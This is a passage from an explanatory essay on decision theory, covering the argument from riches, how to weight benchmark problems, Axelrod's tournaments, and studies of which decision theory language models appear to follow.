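Wells looks for a case in which a causalist ends up with more total wealth than another agent with the same opportunities. He returns to the box that the agent can take for free or buy for $3,000. A fair coin determines whether the box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. After the coin toss, a reliable predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box, and sets a light.

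| | She predicts the agent will take it for free | She predicts the agent will buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | She tosses another coin |
| Invoice in the box | She tosses another coin | Light off |

The agent can look at the light at no charge before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If the agent buys, the predictor must have predicted this, and the light could then be on only if the box contains the cheque. Buying is therefore worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If the agent takes the box for free, the probability that it contains the cheque is 2/3, so taking it is worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667. The agent therefore buys. If the light is off, buying is worth 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667, while taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, so the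 agent also buys.

Before looking, the EDT agent can foresee that looking will lead it to buy, which averages −$2,000. If it pays the fee instead, it will take the box for free and average $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000, so it pays. A CDT agent knows that buying can't change what is in the box, so it looks, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and averages $1,000.

Wells's Appendix A repeats the calculation for a 99% reliable predictor and gets the same averages, −$1,000 and $1,000. Buying then beats taking the box for free by about $224 under either light (the appendix gives $200 because Wells rounds the probabilities). The case needs a very good predictor because, below about 97% accuracy, an EDT agent that looked would also take the box for free and would have no reason to pay the fee.

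The coin settles the contents of the box before the predictor acts, so Wells says that the agents have equal opportunities and blames EDT for the $2,000 difference. One objection is that the EDT agent lacks only the ability to bind itself to taking the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't bind itself either and still does better, so this shared inability can't explain the difference. His conclusion doesn't extend to agents that choose a whole policy in advance. Any policy averages $1,000 minus $3,000 times the chance of buying, so an updateless EDT agent would look at the light, never buy, and average $1,000 too.

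In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that the example conflates four possible decision problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also claims that in another case CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents but end up worse off. According to Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), the reply to Wells is that the agents have different evidence from the start, because each knows which theory it will follow after seeing the light.

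We can see the effect of separating the problems by giving both agents the same evidence at each point, again with a perfect predictor.

| What the agent knows | EDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hasn't looked, expects to take the box for free after looking | Looks, $1,000 | Looks, $1,000 |
| Hasn't looked, expects to buy after looking | Pays the fee, −$1,000 | Pays the fee, −$1,000 |
| The light is on | Buys, $3,000 | Takes it for free, $2,667 |
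| The light is off | Buys, −$3,667 | Takes it for free, −$4,000 |

The EDT agent never does worse in this table. But buyers see the light on only a quarter of the time, compared with three-quarters for people who take the box for free. Over all rounds, buyers average 0.25 × $3,000 − 0.75 × $3,667 ≈ −$2,000, against $1,000 for the others. Grouping people by what they know makes buying look better, just as grouping them by what is in the box makes two-boxing look better.

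Weatherson doubts that Ahmed can use this defence. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent who knows its own theory expects an empty box, and an EDT agent who knows its own theory expects a full one. If agents' different beliefs about their own choices make a comparison unfair, the original argument against CDT also fails. An evidentialist could answer that the agents only need to have the same beliefs before they settle on a choice, but the agents in Wells's example could also have the same beliefs until they work out what their theories recommend.

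### Experiments on theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares decision theory to medical research, where a scientist changes one thing and measures the effect. If the experimenter varies the act in Newcomb's problem, two-boxing earns more. One-boxing earns more if she instead varies, before the prediction is made, which theory people follow, as in the randomised studies described earlier. Greene favours varying the theory, arguing that rationality shouldn't be a handicap for people with accurate beliefs and equal abilities.

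EDT doesn't pass this test in general, because its followers do badly when the boxes are transparent. The test also doesn't favour every choice that brings good news. In the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, changing people's decision theory doesn't change who has the lesion, so following a theory that rules out smoking only deprives them of the pleasure of smoking.

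Greene also considers an agent who must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, knowing that Death has predicted which and will be waiting there. The agent can buy a coin for $1 whose fall Death can't predict. About half of those who use the coin survive, and nearly everyone else dies, so a theory should recommend buying it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent refuses because it treats Death's location as independent of its choice. It already acts as if it had at least an even chance of surviving, so the coin doesn't seem to improve its chances.

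For an idealised test, Greene requires accurate beliefs, unlimited computing power and rewards that don't refer to the agent's theory. An experimenter can replace unlimited computing power with fixed abilities and a time limit, which brings the test close to bounded optimality. The experimenter then has to decide how much weight to give each problem.

No existing theory fully satisfies Greene. Edward McClennen's "resolute" agents keep resolutions that were worth making, but they one-box only if someone warns them before the prediction. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" agents follow the strategy they would have chosen before they had any evidence. The causal version of this theory recommends one-boxing only if the agent, without any evidence, would have thought there was more than about a 0.1% chance that the prediction had not yet been made. Nobody knows how to set that probability. Greene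 suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate test.

### Whether FDT agents do better

Schwarz disputes the claim that FDT agents earn more than their rivals. Among agents who have received a blackmail letter, or who can see a full box, CDT agents do better. FDT agents do better only if the evaluator also counts how seldom they receive the letter and how often they see a full box. Schwarz thinks it reasonable to count this when it results from the agent's own dispositions. But an engineer who cares about lifetime earnings could instead build CDT agents that care about others or are too proud to pay blackmailers. Changing what an agent values can produce much of the behaviour that FDT recommends, though it wouldn't make an agent one-box in Newcomb's problem.

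He also gives a case where following FDT seems to make life worse. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not at all. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. A CDT agent in his position has no children and is happy.

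One commenter objected that the comparison is unfair, because not having children threatens the FDT agent's existence but has no downside for the CDT agent. Another argued that the story is inconsistent, since the father's existence didn't depend on his choice in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man needs only a reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. No existing version of FDT is precise enough to settle what the theory recommends here.

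Schwarz's more general complaint is that FDT wins only if the phrase "depends only on the agent's behaviour" is read in a way that suits FDT. If the phrase means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect.

### A game that either theory can win

Weatherson holds that for almost any two theories, someone can construct one case where followers of the first earn more and another where followers of the second do. In his example, only the player sees how a fair coin lands. The player then says "Up" or "Down", and a demon tries to guess how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted, almost infallibly, what the player would say for each side of the coin. The player's payoffs are as follows.

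| Coin | Player says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, an EDT agent expects the demon to have predicted its answer. If the agent says "Up" after both sides, the demon learns nothing and guesses at random, so "Up" is worth (40 + 28)/2 = 34. If the agent says "Down" after tails, the demon works out that the coin fell tails and the agent gets 44, so it says "Down". But its answers now reveal the coin after heads as well, where it gets only 40, so its average is (40 + 44)/2 = 42.

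A player who follows a causal theory of the kind Gallow defends chooses "Up" after tails. The demon then always guesses at random, so the player averages (40 + 400)/2 = 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall.

If the 400 becomes 50, both theories give the same advice as before, but the causal player now averages 39.5 and the EDT player does better. The causal player averages more only if this payoff is above 60. The payoff is available only after heads, where the theories agree, so it doesn't affect what either theory recommends where they differ. Weatherson concludes that EDT's supporters can't consistently use the argument from riches, because it depends on which theory would have been best to adopt at the outset, while an agent following EDT considers only what can still happen. He leaves open whether the argument is available to supporters of FDT, which does evaluate choices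 from the outset.

### Whether any condition is neutral

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz argues that such comparisons always beg the question, including those that favour his own view, CDT. A comparison is relevant only if the agents face the same choice, and the two sides disagree about what makes two choices the same. He sees no independent reason to prefer either side's answer.

For problems like Newcomb's, he seems to be right. The same-evidence condition groups agents by what EDT takes as given, and the same-circumstances condition by what CDT takes as given, so an evaluator who adopts either has already decided the dispute. The behaviour-only condition is more informative, because it rules out alphabetical decision theory without referring to any particular theory. But it still depends on what the agent would do in situations it isn't in, which CDT and EDT agents who can see inside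 the boxes regard as irrelevant.

The conditions agree in many ordinary cases. When only a fair coin determines what is in the box, people who buy it for $3,000 do worse however an evaluator groups them, so we can call them irrational without settling the larger dispute.

A designer can also compare results without settling whether one-boxing is rational, since even causalists would choose to become one-boxers before the prediction. In the $10,000 version of the game, she can compare $900,000 for a one-boxer with $110,000 for a two-boxer, provided that the predictor will examine the finished agent. If the predictor relies only on where the agent comes from, building a one-boxer just loses $10,000. The designer's comparison ranks programs for a stated environment and time of choice, and a causalist can accept the ranking while still calling the one-boxer's act irrational.

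## Choosing the test problems and adding up the scores

A designer who tests two agents on several problems may find that each agent wins some, so she needs a rule for combining the results. The table gives the average winnings, in dollars, of an EDT agent and a CDT agent on three problems from earlier sections: Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, Newcomb Coin Toss, and the blackmail letter about termites, with a 10% chance of termites. The averages are calculated from the point before any prediction is made, which suits a designer, although a two-boxer would object to the first row.

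| | EDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Termite letter | −100,900 | −100,000 |
| Average | 296,033 | −29,333 |
| Worst result | −100,900 | −100,000 |
| Problems won | 1 | 2 |

Neither agent dominates the other, where dominating means doing at least as well on every problem and better on at least one. The EDT agent has the higher average score, but the CDT agent scores higher on more problems and its worst result is better than the EDT agent's.

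Dominance requires no weights or common scale, but it often fails to rank two agents. A weighted average, Σ p(E) V(f, E), nearly always ranks them, but the ranking depends on the weights and on the size of the stakes. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of the blackmail problem in which a stock-trading agent has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal, and the blackmailer asks for $100 million. On average, an EDT agent loses $100.2 million in this version and a CDT agent loses $0.6 million. If we use this version instead of the termite letter, the CDT agent has the higher weighted average. We could rescale each problem so that the better agent scores 1 and the worse one 0, but averaging would then amount to counting wins.

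Judging agents by their worst result ignores everything else. In the table, a difference of $900 on the termite letter outweighs $979,000 on Newcomb's problem. If the set includes a problem on which every agent is bound to do terribly, all agents tie. (Using regret, the shortfall from the best available result, avoids that tie.)

In a tournament, the agents play one another. Each agent's opponents are its test problems, so the list of entrants determines the weights.

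### When every possible problem counts the same

The no-free-lunch theorems show that if an evaluator avoids choosing weights by counting every possible problem equally, all methods do equally well. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. Each morning, a program predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible ways of predicting. Each of the 128 makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history, so its average error rate is 1/2.

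This happens because, whatever the program has seen so far, half of the remaining histories continue with a tasty bowl and half with a bad one. Unequal weights break the tie. Suppose "always tasty" and "never tasty" each have weight 1/4, and the other six histories have weight 1/12 each. A program that predicts a tasty bowl on the first day and then repeats the previous day's result has an average error rate of about 0.39. If it instead predicts the opposite of the previous day's result after the first day, its average error rate is about 0.61.

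*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes similar results for search. On average over all possible landscapes, a program that looks for the lowest point by walking downhill does no better than one that walks uphill. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Igel and Toussaint) gives the exact condition for such a tie when the set of problems is finite. The problems must be equally likely, and shuffling the values among the options of any problem must give a problem that is also in the set. Practical sets are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, a set of smooth landscapes fails it because shuffling the heights in a smooth landscape usually gives a jagged one.

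Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that using equal weights means assuming that learning is impossible, since even after a hundred tasty bowls the next is as likely to be bad as tasty. They see no reason to accept this assumption. Wolpert replies to such criticism that equal weights are a mathematical tool, and that he doesn't recommend believing in them. He adds that knowing only that the real weights are unequal doesn't favour any particular method, because a method's results depend on how well it fits those weights. An evaluator who ranks methods over many problems therefore has to choose weights and defend them.

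### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose weights based on simplicity. Their measure covers every computable environment. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

summed over all computable environments μ in which the total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen "reference machine", which works roughly like a choice of programming language. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

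Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure performance over a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

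Suppose chess takes 20 bits to describe and a simpler game takes 10, though realistic figures would be much larger. A program that scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else has a universal intelligence of about 0.00000095. A program that scores only 0.01 at the simpler game and 0 at everything else has about ten times as much. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a simple program that records which actions have paid off.

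AIXI is the agent with the highest universal intelligence. It uses the weights as its initial probabilities for which environment it is in, and updates them as it makes observations. At each step, it considers every possible course of future events and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Universal intelligence is this expected reward calculated at the start, so no policy can score higher.

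Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore look for an approximation that could serve as a practical test. Universal intelligence also doesn't account for the computing resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter consider limits on these resources either superfluous or wrong in a definition of intelligence.

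### How the reference machine changes the verdict

K depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes it by at most a constant, because a fixed translation program lets one machine run the other's programs. When the task is to predict a computable sequence, the switch adds only a limited number of mistakes. The bound is much less useful when an agent acts, because one early action can determine all later rewards, and a 10-bit difference in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that agents' ranks can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

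Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of weights can change an agent's score. Suppose AIXI, built with one reference machine, starts by going left. An evaluator can design an environment where going left first leads to no reward ever again, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. She can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight and still give every other environment some weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.999. By a similar method, she can bring any computable policy, even doing nothing, as close to the top score as she likes.

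A bad choice of machine can also make AIXI itself perform badly, because AIXI uses the weights as its prior. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic prior", which gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally while AIXI follows some given policy but gives AIXI no reward ever again if it deviates. AIXI could test whether it is in this world only by deviating. As long as it follows the policy, its observations fit this world and the normal one equally well, so this world never becomes less probable.

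If the threat has a probability of 10/11, deviating is worth at most 1/11 (about 0.09) on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a higher reward from doing so. For instance, if the policy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI scores 1/3, although random guessing would score 1/2. Extra exploration can correct a bad prior, but Leike and Hutter point out that the agent may then have to try actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

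A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. An evaluator could accept every Pareto optimal policy without choosing weights, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For example, consider a policy of always doing nothing. Any rival that does better in some environment must at some point act differently after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that does nothing at that point, and no reward to any other agent. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate.

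A stricter condition, balanced Pareto optimality, does exclude some policies. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a policy meets this condition exactly when it has the highest universal intelligence, so which policies qualify again depends on the reference machine.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments for programs that played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first had 14 entries plus a program that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points per match. It also won the second tournament, which had 63 programs, and many readers concluded that it was a good general-purpose strategy.

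*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores from the first tournament, which show how much the result depended on which programs entered. The runner-up averaged 500 points, just behind tit-for-tat. Against the program that finished ninth, tit-for-tat scored 597 and the runner-up scored 310. Without that program, the runner-up would have won by 514 to 498.

Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents each had outscored. Tit-for-tat came last, because it can never outscore an opponent, and the program that came first had finished near the bottom on points. They then tried a two-stage format, using every way of dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, and the original runner-up won 30%.

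Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which resembles tit-for-tat but can break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31%. Small additions to the field made little difference. When Knight and colleagues added each of 209 other strategies in turn, tit-for-tat won in about 85% of cases.

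Larger changes made more difference. When all 272 strategies played together, the best original entry, Borufsen's program, came 16th, and machine learning had produced most of the programs above it. Borufsen's program also finished ahead of tit-for-tat in the original field when each move had a 1% chance of being flipped. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, tit-for-tat didn't win any of 50,000 tournaments among 176 strategies. Tit-for-tat does well among programs that mostly cooperate, and the second tournament had many such programs, partly because the entrants knew how the first had ended.

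### Duplicated tasks

Including the same task twice can change a ranking too. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which adding a near-copy of one task reverses the order of three agents.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Near-copy of task 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 83.75 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84.75 |
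| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 87.5 |

Nash averaging derives the task weights from an imaginary game. One player picks an agent to maximise the score, and the other picks a task to minimise it. Both can randomise. Each task's weight is the probability that the second player picks it in equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

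For the three original tasks, this gives weights of about 0.70 for task 1, 0.30 for task 3 and nothing for task 2. A and C tie at about 85.06, just ahead of B at 85. Adding the near-copy of task 3 changes neither the weights nor the scores, because task 3 keeps the score slightly lower than the copy does. If the copy were exact, the two versions would share the 0.30 equally.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 54 Atari games. Humans tied for first place with the best programs of the time. This suggests that the programs had seemed better than humans partly because the set contained many games that suited the programs.

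*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks, as it does here by ignoring task 2, and that evaluators can't give important tasks more weight. If an assistant will spend half its time on email, its designer may want email tasks to count for half the score. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users may have good reason to disagree with the weights.

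### A procedure for a fair trial

An evaluator can't avoid choosing problems and weights, but she can avoid choosing them to suit a favourite agent.

1. Fix the problems, the weights and the rule for combining scores before seeing any results. The weights should reflect how often the agents will meet each kind of problem, and the scores should reflect what is at stake. Near-copies should share one weight unless the agents will meet that kind of problem especially often. For a tournament, the evaluator also has to fix the entrants and the format.

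2. Match computation and information. Every agent should have the same machine, time limit and description of the problem, and none should carry information from one trial to the next unless all may do so. Knight and colleagues found a fault of this kind in the surviving code of the program that came second in Axelrod's second tournament. It didn't reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves between matches. The corrected program came 12th, although nobody knows whether the fault affected the original result.

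3. Report each problem separately, along with how much the results vary between runs. Readers who prefer other weights can then work out their own verdict. Repeated runs matter because a single rerun of Axelrod's second tournament has a 37% chance of producing a winner other than tit-for-tat.

4. Vary the weights to see whether the verdict survives. In the example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A leads when the three original tasks count equally. If the weight of task 3 rises from 33% to 39% and the other two share the rest equally, C leads instead, so the evaluator shouldn't declare A the better agent. In the comparison of EDT and CDT agents at the start of this section, the EDT agent has the higher average as long as Newcomb's problem has more than about 0.15% of the weight and the other two problems share the rest equally. That verdict survives most changes in the weights, but if the designer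 expects her agent never to face Newcomb's problem and drops it from the set, the CDT agent wins.

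## Testing which notion an existing AI system fits

The designer in the last section could calculate her agents' winnings because she knew which decision theory each agent followed. Nobody programs a decision theory into a language model, so we have to infer its notion of rationality from its behaviour if we want to know how it would act in Newcomb's problem or towards a copy of itself.

### Designing a test

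A useful test uses choices on which the candidate notions disagree. Newcomb's problem and the termite letter together distinguish EDT, CDT and FDT, because only CDT agents take both boxes and only EDT agents pay the letter's sender.

The test also has to specify what the agent believes and wants. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe agents that act to bring their observations closer to the ones they prefer. They attribute any odd behavior by such an agent to a mistaken belief, an unusual preference or a wrong assumption about the world, and never to the decision mechanism. Anyone can defend any decision rule this way unless the evaluator specifies the agent's beliefs and preferences beforehand.

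Suppose a model cooperates with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. This looks like EDT, but a CDT agent would also cooperate if it valued the other player's points at 0.8 of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating would be worth 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 to it and defecting would be worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating would be worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 and defecting 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The evaluator can separate the two explanations by replacing the copy with an unrelated program. The altruistic CDT agent will still cooperate, while a selfish EDT agent will defect.

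Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose checking that an agent's behaviour stays the same under irrelevant edits to a task and changes under relevant ones. In Newcomb's problem, for example, changing the colour of the boxes shouldn't affect the agent's choice, but changing the predictor's accuracy can. If the accuracy drops from 99% to 50%, one-boxing is worth $500,000 on average and two-boxing $501,000, so EDT and FDT agents should switch to two-boxing. A model that one-boxes in both versions follows neither theory.

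The evaluator should also repeat each question, because a language model's output is usually partly random. A model that defects in ten trials out of ten might still cooperate up to 26% of the time (at 95% confidence). She should also try several computation budgets, since a model that two-boxes on a small budget may have failed to work out the problem.

### A learner that settles on two boxes

For simple learning programs, theory can partly replace testing. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. The rewards in these environments depend on the agent's policy as well as its action.

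In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability q finds 10 in the opaque box with probability q. The transparent box always holds 5. One-boxing therefore pays 10q on average and two-boxing pays 10q + 5, so the agent's overall average is

q × 10q + (1 − q)(10q + 5) = 5 + 5q.

The best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10. But the agent finds that two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing whatever its current policy is, so it shifts towards two-boxing and ends up earning 5.

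Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this. If such an agent settles on a policy and its value estimates become accurate, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action the agent takes is a best action given that it follows that policy. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this problem. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action. An agent that stops exploring early can settle on one-boxing because it never learns that two-boxing would pay more.

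A measure that holds the environment fixed can miss the loss. For example, the two-boxer would score perfectly on the value loss that Qian and colleagues use once the predictor expected two-boxing.

In the problem where Death predicts whether the agent will go to Damascus or Aleppo, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally explores can't do this, so it keeps changing its policy and never settles. Bell and colleagues also simulated agents that choose more randomly at first and gradually become more decisive. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and these agents reliably learned it if they became decisive slowly enough.

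The same problem can arise outside thought experiments. Suppose a self-driving car randomly chooses a careful or an aggressive style each day, and other drivers can't tell which. Careful driving may do better in this trial. But if every car of that type drives carefully and people know it, they may cut in front of these cars, so journeys take longer than the careful ones did in the trial. Aryal and colleagues, whose infra-Bayesian agent evaluates whole policies, cite the work of Bell and colleagues as a reason for doing so.

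### What language models say about decision theory

The theorem covers learners that keep a value estimate for each action, and language models don't usually learn this way. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) reports tests of language models on two kinds of question. Capability questions, such as what CDT recommends in a given story, have a correct answer. Attitude questions ask what the agent should do, or which theory is right. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to give answers that favored EDT over CDT on the attitude questions.

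The current question set, DTBench, has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. According to Epoch AI, random guessing gets 40% of the capability questions right, and a second expert checked every answer. The capability questions test whether a model understands evidential and causal decision theory well enough for its answers to the attitude questions to be informative.

The models in the 2024 study are now out of date, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, shows the same pattern in newer models. When Anthropic let its models use more computation per question, their capability scores and their agreement with EDT both rose.

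"Agreement with EDT" may be the wrong description, though. At the highest computation setting, Mythos 5 mentioned FDT in most of its answers to the attitude questions. In 102 answers, it worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of these, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer over CDT's. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. FDT therefore fits 100 of the 102 answers, EDT 92 and CDT 10.

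Only the 12 answers on which FDT and EDT disagree can help show which of the two the model fits better. Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends, so the count relies on the model's own judgement of that. The count also includes only answers in which the model mentioned FDT, which probably biases it toward FDT.

The question set makes FDT hard to detect. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion of an earlier Claude model, explains that only a few questions separate EDT from updateless theories such as FDT. Others ask whether the model agrees more with EDT or with CDT, which is awkward for a supporter of FDT because FDT's recommendations are mostly closer to EDT's, but its formula is structurally closer to CDT's.

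### Training a model to defect

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning. Some researchers expect this to push models towards CDT, because it favours actions that cause high rewards. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a test of this idea on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model.

The model played a Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of itself. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 1, and mutual defection gave each 0. If only one player defected, that player got 2 and the other lost 1. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average payoff against the other 15. They then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

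Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and scores (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47. Each defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and scores 24/15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training strengthens defection and weakens cooperation. This happens even though a group that always cooperated would average 1 and one that always defected would average 0.

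After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. So training in one kind of game changed what the model said about decision theory in general.

The experimenters chose the set-up to produce the effect easily, and they think it very unlikely that developers train released models on games this close to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. One reader who favours FDT thought FDT should probably recommend defecting here too. If so, the model's defections in training don't show that it had adopted CDT, and the evidence for that comes from its answers to other questions. The same post reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 answers, so whatever multi-agent training those models had did not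 make them favour CDT.

### Cooperation with a similar model

A model that endorses FDT in a discussion might still defect when it has to choose. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested choices directly in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by having nine language models play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times.

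| Model | Response to higher similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Moves from always defecting to always cooperating |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates up to 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then returns to defecting |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves throughout, with slightly more cooperation |

The six models in the top row began to cooperate every time at a similarity of between 60% and 80%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time, which is evidence against general altruism as the explanation. So is the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly cited their own payoff and seldom the total for both players.

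The score alone doesn't determine the models' beliefs. Some models treated it as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did. Most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, and a few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of whatever they did. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an EDT agent that makes the first assumption cooperates above 33% similarity, while one that makes the second cooperates only above 71%, the threshold calculated earlier for near-copies. An evaluator who sees a model defect at 50% therefore can't tell whether it rejects EDT or follows it under the second assumption.

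In another test, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score carries no information about how the other player will choose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored it, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. The other models' cooperation looks more like a response to the word "similarity" than like EDT with accurate beliefs.

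When the similarity score was real, the models' behavior also depended on how it was produced. On a set of very hard exam questions, the models seldom gave the same answers, and when Kundu and colleagues used the rate of agreement as the score, the models almost always defected. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and achieved about 62% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with about 2% when the score was the rate of agreement. A model could follow the same decision rule in both cases and still behave differently, because its beliefs about the other player had changed.

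### Economic rationality and utility functions

Other tests start from economics. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) divided economic rationality into many skills, tested 14 language models on them, and let users choose how much weight each skill gets in the final report. *STEER-ME* (2025) extended the approach to 58 elements of reasoning about supply and demand and tested 27 models. Developers have since replaced the models tested, but the method is still useful because it generates new questions automatically. Because these benchmarks have answer keys, they measure how well a model meets a standard the evaluator has already chosen. They can't show which standard a model follows when several disagree.

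In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, assigned each outcome a utility, and checked how well the utilities predicted the choices. This test doesn't require knowing which choices are correct. More capable models had more consistent preferences, with fewer of the cycles that the transitivity axiom forbids.

A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since 2 of the 8 possible patterns of choices are cycles. A low rate of cycles rules out random answers, but it doesn't show that the model's choices depend on what the outcomes are. A model that always picked whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle. Rewording the outcomes would reveal this, because the model's choices would change with the spelling. Asking each question in both orders would reveal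 whether a model favours the first option listed.

The models in these tests also chose between descriptions of outcomes, and their choices didn't bring any of those outcomes about. An evaluator could test whether the fitted utilities guide action by giving a model a task with two routes, only one of which leads to an outcome it chose in these tests, and recording which route it takes.

### When guessing is rational

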